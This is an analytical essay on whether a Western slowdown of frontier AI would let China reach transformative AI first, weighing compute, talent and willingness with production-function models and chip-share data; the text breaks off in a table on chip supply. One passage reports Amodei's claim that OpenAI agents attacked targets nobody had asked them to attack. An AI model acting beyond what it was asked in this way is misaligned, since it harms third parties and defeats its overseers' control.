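# Would other countries reach transformative AI first if the West restricted frontier development?

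## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done that yet. The companies closest to building one are mostly American, and since 2023 a growing number of people, lately including the heads of those companies, have called for the work to slow down or stop. The usual reply is that someone else, most often China, would then get there first.

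This reply is a prediction, and it is right if AI progress depends mainly on things that other countries have or can get, such as researchers and the will to continue. It is much weaker if progress depends mainly on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on), because the West, meaning the United States and its allies, controls most of it.

### What the words mean

Politicians rarely use the term "transformative AI". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Researchers more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or of superintelligence, which far exceeds the best of them. A country could reach one of these milestones years before it reaches another. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen things in which a country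 can "lead in AI", including benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence and technical education, and points out that different countries could lead in different ones.

Frontier development is research and training aimed at models more capable than any that exist, so reproducing last year's best model does not count.

A restriction is any rule that slows or stops frontier development in the countries it binds. The mildest kind requires companies to report what they are training and let outsiders test it, which takes staff time and perhaps delays work by some weeks. Pacing is a stronger restriction, under which companies keep training better models but more slowly than they could. A halt stops capability research for a time. People who argue about "a slowdown" often have different rules in mind, and the objection about China has far more force against a ten-year halt than against a duty to hand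 over test results.

The country that would supposedly race ahead is better called "unrestricted" than "unregulated", meaning that the particular restriction does not bind it, whatever other AI rules it has. Under a purely American law, France and Britain would be unrestricted countries as well as China. China makes companies register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment, and Garekar notes that it is pursuing its own AI governance. The United States also has some control over AI. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity guard rails, though it had to use export-control law because no AI-specific safety law existed.

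### Who arrives first, and when anyone arrives

"China would get there first" and "a restriction would achieve nothing" are different claims, though they sound similar. A restriction could achieve something even if China reached transformative AI first.

Suppose that without a restriction the West would reach transformative AI in year 5 and China in year 7. A five-year halt would move the West's arrival to year 10. If China's pace doesn't change, China arrives first, in year 7, and the halt delays the first arrival by two years. If China slows and arrives in year 9, perhaps because it no longer has new American models to learn from, it is still first, but the delay is four years. If China takes until year 12, the West arrives first and the delay is the full five years.

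Formally, let W and C be the two arrival years without a restriction, h the time the halt costs the West, and C′ China's arrival year under the halt. The date then moves by

min(W + h, C′) − min(W, C).

The order of arrival depends only on whether C′ is smaller than W + h.

Whether the date or the order of arrival matters more depends on what one fears. People who doubt that anybody can control a very capable AI should care mostly about the date, because a delay gives safety research more time whoever is ahead. The order will matter most to people who fear what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with such a system. Many people fear both and switch from one concern to the other in the middle of an argument.

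### The six premises

Few people who raise the objection spell it out. Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debating, calls the usual version an "incomplete link chain". His complaint is mainly about the step from a Chinese lead to Chinese domination, but the earlier steps have gaps as well. Filled in, they look like this:

1. The restriction binds only the West. If China accepted the same rule and kept to it, the objection would lapse.
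2. Someone outside still wants to continue. A government, company or investor there must be ready to pay for frontier development and bear its risks, even after the leaders have stopped and explained why.
3. They have the researchers or can get them, whether by training their own or by hiring people who leave the West.
4. They have the compute, can get it, or can do without it.
5. They can advance without a Western frontier to copy. Followers can now read American papers and practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. After a halt there would be nothing new to copy.
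6. They finish before the West resumes and finishes.

All six premises have to hold for the conclusion about who arrives first, and how hard each is to satisfy depends on the restriction. Under pacing, the Western frontier keeps moving, so premise 5 hardly comes into play, but premise 6 is demanding because the follower has to overtake a leader that is still advancing. Under a halt, premise 6 is easier to satisfy because the leader has stopped, but premise 5 becomes demanding because the follower has to make the remaining progress on its own.

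It is also easy to overestimate the chance that a chain of premises like this holds. If premise 1 is taken as given and someone gives each of the other five an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That may be enough to reject a restriction if one thinks the result would be terrible, but it is far from the certainty that most political statements express with "China will."

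The weaker claim that the West would lose some of its lead requires only premises 1 and 2 and some progress by the follower. Such a loss is close to certain under any serious halt. Much of the political rhetoric is about losing this "edge", which speakers then treat as losing the whole race.

The premises also do not establish whether China reaching transformative AI first would be worse than the dangers a restriction is meant to reduce. Bauschard raises this point in criticizing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but Bauschard observes that when Amodei discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey whichever state builds them.

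### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The fear that another country would reach transformative AI first predates the proposals to pause development. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to 2021 and 2022, when American concern shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general to the possibility that China might reach AGI first. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

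In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. It made no exception for any country, but nearly all the laboratories able to train such systems were American or American-owned, so people immediately asked whether a pause would help China.

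On the Effective Altruism Forum, a poster called DMMF complained that people met every mention of a pause with "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that nobody seriously challenged it. DMMF doubted the claim because China had trouble obtaining chips, had a thin record of cutting-edge invention, and had a ruling party that powerful AI might threaten. The second of these reasons has aged badly. One reply held that the Chinese leadership already worried about global catastrophes. Another, from someone who had spent almost a decade in China, answered that it was easy to express such worries while China had no advanced systems to hold back. The most useful reply said that China very likely couldn't build AGI alone in a year but probably could in a century, which makes the objection about the length of the restriction at least as much as about China.

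Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported this objection, though with growing reservations. On the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed companies down "absolutely correct". In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic maintained that democracies must lead in AI, but it also described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and said democracies have a substantial lead in it. If both claims about compute are right, premise 4 is the weakest premise in the objection Amodei endorsed.

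By July 2026 Amodei had joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories in asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Critics called the signatories naive about China, among other things, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). *America First*, an essay on the same proposal, argued instead that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that pacing needs global coordination only if China might otherwise overtake the United States. It therefore asked whether the United States could pace AI by itself.

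The subject became front-page politics in September. On the 8th a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Four days later came Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable swarm, he feared, might take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

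- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, which Anthropic would accept at once whatever others did;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, with due attention to how anyone would verify it.

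Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He thought the 2023 letter had made "little sense" when it appeared, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. But he wrote that an extra year or two would be well spent now.

Amodei answers the objection by saying that American companies may slow down, but that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they hold over Chinese ones. If they slowed further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the passage and objects that Amodei offers no evidence for his suggestion that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Amodei would also extend the American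 lead by denying China chips and chip-making equipment, cracking down on distillation and tightening security at American companies. He is in effect trying to make premises 4 and 5 false by policy. The plan is coherent, but it fits awkwardly with his third step, which needs China's cooperation.

He also has a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay the same day. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, did not doubt their sincerity but noted that each had large competitive and financial interests in the outcome.

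The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN a moratorium was out of the question because "China will overlap us". Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that companies could slow down voluntarily and that he saw a need for independent auditors and transparency. So Johnson was rejecting something stronger than Amodei had asked for, and his own ideas come close to the mildest kind of restriction. Trump called the warnings "a hoax". Both men had midterm elections seven weeks away, and Trump regards AI as an engine of the economy. Garekar also records the views of Jensen Huang, who finds the risks overblown and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and of David Sacks,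 a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, who suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the objection most starkly a few days before the essay appeared. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China were to pull away on AI. Amodei quoted him with approval. Bessent later insisted that the laboratories answer for their own risks. By early October he was promising that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reported that he also told Congress that Chinese firms distil American models. He meant this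 as a reason to compete harder, but it is also a reason to doubt premise 5, because a follower that learns from American models will learn less once the Americans stop making better ones.

Chinese commentators mostly rejected the framing of the debate. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, experts described both American camps as protectionists who want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw Anthropic as protecting itself against cheap Chinese open-source models. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print these views, and none of the experts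 in Qi's article addressed what Chinese laboratories would do if the Americans stopped.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that if he slacked off or even obstructed the work, other companies' models would still develop and end his career, so he had no choice but to join the arms race (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). This is the American objection made by someone on the Chinese side. His intention to continue can be read as support for premise 2, though a Western halt would remove a good part of his stated reason, which is that everyone else is continuing.

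Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic had gone public, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and proposes legislation instead. The legislation would let the government block a training run and would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news.

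The sharpest disagreement with this second essay came from people who want to slow down more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is far shorter, so a slowdown limited to the length of that lead would be too short. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

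## What it means for compute, talent or willingness to be the bottleneck

Frontier development needs researchers, compute and somebody willing to pay for both. It would stop if any one of these were completely missing, so all three are essential. The bottleneck is the one that would speed progress most if there were slightly more of it.

Different laboratories can have different bottlenecks, which matters for the objection about China. Suppose an American laboratory is short of people, with more chips than its staff can use for good experiments, while a Chinese laboratory is short of compute and its researchers have to wait for chips. Researchers who left America for the Chinese laboratory during a halt would help it little until it also got more chips.

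It also matters whether "a little more" means 1% more or a dollar's worth more. A company that can buy whatever it likes will shift money towards the input that gives more progress per dollar until the returns are equal. After that, it is short only of money. So if a laboratory stays short of one input, it probably can't buy more of it at the going price. Examples include chips under an export ban and star researchers who refuse to move.

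### Substitutes and complements

"Talent or compute?" is really a question about how well one can replace the other. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research compute K and research labour L, and the output F is research effort, which goes into better algorithms. A common form is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

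where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In words, σ measures how readily a laboratory swaps one input for the other when prices change. If researchers become 1% dearer relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. At σ = 1 the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ), and 1% more compute gives about γ% more research effort.

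When σ is zero, every experiment takes a fixed amount of compute and a fixed amount of staff time, so a laboratory with chips for ten experiments and staff for a hundred can run only ten. When σ is infinite, F = γK + (1−γ)L, and enough researchers could replace a whole data centre.

To see how much this matters, suppose γ is ½, a leader has one unit of each input, and a follower has the same number of researchers but a ninth of the compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American compute advantage over China at roughly ninefold.

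| σ | Follower's research effort (leader = 1) | Researchers the follower needs to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.56 | 1.9 times as many |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 0.33 | 9 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | no number is enough; the ceiling is 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.11 | no number is enough; the ceiling is 0.11 |

When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and a country with enough talent can make up for missing chips. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of chips limits what the country can achieve however many people it hires. People who say China will manage because it has plenty of engineers are assuming, usually without noticing, that σ is well above 1.

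The weight γ matters too, and ½ is only a convenient choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American research spending. AI companies divide their spending differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (or Zhipu), spent between two and a half and three times as much on research compute as on staff. If σ is near one and these companies spend sensibly, the shares imply a γ of about 0.6 for Anthropic and above 0.7 for the two Chinese companies. The true values may be higher, since some of the staff work in sales or accounting, though the Anthropic figures are based on press reports of the company's own projections.

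### Where willingness comes in

Willingness determines how much K and L somebody buys, so it isn't a separate input in the formula. With this kind of function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so a government that doubles its budget at constant prices gets twice the research effort.

That works only while both inputs are for sale. Suppose the follower in the table can't obtain more chips and uses its extra money to double its research staff. Its research effort rises by 41% if σ = 1, but by only 5% if σ = 0.5. Determination therefore helps a country much less if it can't get more chips.

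American companies can pay for the compute, and their willingness to do so has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Nobody can quadruple the supply of experienced researchers in a year, which may be one reason the industry spends its money mainly on chips.

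A determined government could also change how existing chips are used. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of AI competition by an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with half going to capability research at full speed. Under that split, a state could double the compute for capability research without buying more chips by ordering its companies to drop the other two uses. It could also pool several companies' chips in one project. Both steps would be expensive because customers would go elsewhere, but a halt in the West might lead a government to consider them.

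### The square-root rule

In Gan's model, the pace of progress equals research compute to the power ε, multiplied by a productivity term that rises as AI models improve. Gan sets ε at ½, so at a given level of productivity, a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, which agrees with his estimate that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast. If one project could use the entire ninefold national advantage, the same square-root relationship would make its research three times as fast. Work that took the leader a year would then take the follower three years, provided that both started with equally good models and the follower had nothing to copy.

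By the same rule, taking away half of a follower's chips slows its research by 29%, which is a useful delay but well short of stopping it. Gan assumed the exponent of ½ for an illustrative scenario and did not estimate it. With an exponent of 0.3, a ninefold edge gives less than twice the speed, and with 0.7 it gives nearly five times.

### Are researchers and compute substitutes?

The one serious attempt to measure σ at frontier laboratories produced two estimates that are about as far apart as they could be. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on wages, headcount, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because some of these companies are young, the data cover 27 company-years.

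Their method follows from the definition of σ. Over the decade compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the increase in compute per researcher shows how willing the laboratories were to swap one for the other. In symbols, with w for the wage and r for the price of compute, they fitted

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

and found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

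Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the best current models, rather than just compute. Such experiments require more compute as the models grow. They therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which in practice meant adding the size of its training runs to the equation. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

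The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate fell sharply. The frontier-experiment version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it fits so well. They concede that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

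Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations in several ways. With DeepMind alone, for which the wage data are best, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they were 1.49 and −0.77. When they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate dropped to 0.89, which is below 1 and so slightly on the complements side. Their description of the results as qualitatively the same throughout therefore isn't quite right. Neither estimate is solid enough to base a policy on, because the case for strong substitution is weaker than it looks from the 2.58 figure alone, and the case for strict complements rests on a guess about one ratio.

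The disagreement comes down to how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what will happen at full size, a laboratory with good people and few chips can make a lot of progress.

### Ideas that only work at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of past algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. An earlier analysis of some 230 models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that this fall was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters commonly treat it as a steady gain that large and small laboratories share equally.

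Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the earlier LSTM design to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

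Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, it becomes 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and training data, which also helps mainly in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. For someone training very small models, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold, less than chips alone improved in a decade.

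This is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and small errors in the measured slope grow large over that distance. They did no experiments on training data, stopped at the innovations of 2023 and left out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The 2024 analysis attributed only about a fifth of the total gain to the transformer and found no clear slowdown after it appeared in 2017, which seems odd if one invention produced most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues explain this by the roughly fourfold annual growth in training budgets, which kept increasing the benefit from the old invention.

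If they are broadly right, a laboratory with few chips gains less from the same published idea than one with many. It also has trouble recognising its own best ideas, because those look unimpressive in small tests. Whitfill and Wu assume this second problem in their frontier-experiment version.

Reaching transformative AI depends on absolute scale, and a follower's scale grows too. If its compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory with a ninth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present scale in about 19 months. Having less compute therefore delays the follower by that long, unless something also stops its supply of chips from growing.

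People who design restrictions disagree about how much to rely on compute limits alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because algorithms could keep improving under the cap. The research ban makes sense if researchers can substitute for compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, the cap would also slow algorithmic progress, though not necessarily stop it.

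AI laboratories' spending suggests that research takes a lot of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of that spending that goes into the training runs that produce released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from stock-market filings. The OpenAI figure is rough because Epoch AI relied on press accounts of investor documents and had to guess how many years some of the cost was spread over.

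These numbers make premise 5 (advancing without a Western frontier to copy) look harder to satisfy, because copying lets a company skip much of the exploration, which is the expensive part. One would expect companies that copy to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

### The case for talent

Many people in the industry would still say that talent comes first, and they can point to how companies pay and recruit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn even after adjusting for living costs, and that rich laboratories poach from one another. The companies with the most chips evidently still find it hard to hire good people.

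Efficient Chinese models are the other main piece of evidence. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, while a very speculative estimate for OpenAI's comparable o1 is 4 × 10^25. Scarce compute may even help, because a lab that does small training runs can try strange ideas and lose little when they fail. Small teams have also done well outside language models. In 2021, a group of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with about half the compute.

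High salaries for AI researchers are weaker evidence of a talent bottleneck than they look. When researchers and compute are complements, or even when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, more compute makes each researcher more valuable. With the function K^½ × L^½, for example, a laboratory with nine times the compute per researcher gains three times as much from hiring one more. We would therefore expect laboratories with many chips to pay well even if chips were the bottleneck everywhere else. The pay also draws researchers to those laboratories, and Epoch AI suspects that this is part of why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

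DeepSeek built its efficient model R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. The academics who built their own version of AlphaFold 2 also knew the general outline of the original before they began, and their version scored 80 where the original scored 90. Talented people can evidently copy a breakthrough with relatively little compute, but if the leader stops, the race depends on who can make the next one. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, scaling laws (the rules that predict how performance rises with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This suggests that breakthroughs require a lot of compute but doesn't prove it, because the companies with the most compute also hire many of the best people.

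A better argument for talent is that production functions of this kind treat researchers as interchangeable, when some are much better than others at guessing which experiments are worth running, a skill known in the field as research taste. A team that chooses twice as well learns as much from its chips as an ordinary team with twice as many. By this reasoning, though, the follower with a ninth of the compute would have to choose nine times as well as the leader, and the leader also hires selectively. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

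### When compute becomes labour

All of this assumes that research labour means people. AI systems now do part of the work, and they run on chips. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this by writing labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf the compute available for running AI researchers, c the compute that one of them needs, and A the quality of the algorithms, which lets the same chips run more of them.

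Once the AI term is much larger than H, compute supplies both research inputs, experiments and researchers. In the square-root case, a leader with nine times the compute then has nine times the research effort instead of three, because it has nine times as many of each. The real multiple would be lower, since large teams duplicate work and get in each other's way, but compute would still clearly matter more than it did before automation. For the objection about China, automation makes premise 3 (having the researchers) easier to satisfy and premise 4 (having the compute) harder.

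By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were doing some of the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the humans. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. An agent's workday is not yet worth a person's, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed somebody to step in.

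OpenAI already routinely turns compute into labour. It published a second report in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves models to users. The heaviest users each spent $23,000 a day on agents, roughly the daily pay of sixteen junior researchers on $350,000 a year (about $1,400 per working day).

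Whether it makes research faster is harder to establish. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted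 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But laboratories also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy more of it. He models progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace would then take about three and a half times the labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubled. Once he allows for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic had reason to buy and doesn't observe what it bought, but if he is right, much of the acceleration that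 seemed to come from automated talent depended on more chips.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI itself has doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Tadepalli's adjustment would cast doubt on that conclusion, because the threshold excludes speed-ups from more compute. In September, before METR had reported, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in an interview that the laboratories' published figures were not strong evidence that full automation of AI research was near (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*).

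Research consists of many tasks, and speeding up one of them soon stops helping if the others stay slow. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and nothing can speed up the other half, infinitely fast coding at most doubles the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa of METR made this argument in July about Anthropic's claims of huge gains in coding, though some of his colleagues disagreed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same idea into a model, where better AI gets more research out of each chip and, separately, shrinks the set of tasks that only humans can do. Only the second effect removes the need for people. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and its agents still do very little high-level planning. A few people with good judgement could therefore matter more than ever, while data centres come to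 supply ordinary research skill.

Supporters of a halt should worry most about a follower that automates its research and then accelerates on the chips it already has. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this possibility again depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, research can keep accelerating as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, the AI researchers have to wait for experiments, and research can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. One of their two estimates of σ implies that labour and compute are substitutes, and the other implies that they are complements.

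## Where the computing power is and whether it could be replaced

Premise 4 of the objection concerns compute, and China has far less of it than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures draw on customs records and include the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates of America's lead over China range from three to one to Parrack's nine to one. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share at 75% in 2024 and the Chinese share at 15%, or five to one. CSIS, a Washington think tank, forecast in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. This ratio is low because it counts chips, and many of China's are models that Nvidia weakened to satisfy export rules. CSIS notes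 that the gap in computing power is wider. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by electricity use, gives China about 11% of the world total and assumes a rise to 15% by 2031.

None of these estimates includes all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese laboratories can use somewhat more computing power than China's national share implies.

### Countries and companies

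Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. The table gives its estimates of how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The last row is calculated from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up roughly a third of China's compute.

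| | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All of China | about 2 million | very wide |

OpenAI alone was therefore using nearly as much compute as the whole of China contained.

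Parrack's ratio between individual leading laboratories is only about 3.5 to one. The national ratio is larger because the United States spreads its chips over more companies and uses. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's calculation, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it to other customers or use it for their own products.

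The two ratios are related as follows:

laboratory ratio = national ratio × (American laboratory's share of American compute ÷ Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute)

Substituting nine and 3.5 makes the fraction in brackets 0.39. The Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute must therefore be about 2.6 times the American laboratory's share of American compute. OpenAI had about 11% of the American total at the end of 2025, so its Chinese counterpart would have had nearly 30% of the Chinese total. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates.

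The ratio of computing power between the leading American and Chinese laboratories may grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster. If the leading American companies keep taking a larger share of American chips and Chinese companies don't concentrate theirs as quickly, the ratio between laboratories will rise towards the ratio between countries.

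The least favourable comparison for the United States is between a single American company and a Chinese national project that has every chip in China. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the two would have roughly equal computing power. This is the best comparison for people who raise the objection about China, but few of them use it.

### Who makes the chips

An AI chip passes through several hands before it reaches a data centre, and a country that can't do one of the steps can't make competitive chips. The main steps, as Epoch AI, CSIS and the AI Futures Project describe them, are these:

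| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | American companies | Huawei is building a replacement almost from scratch |
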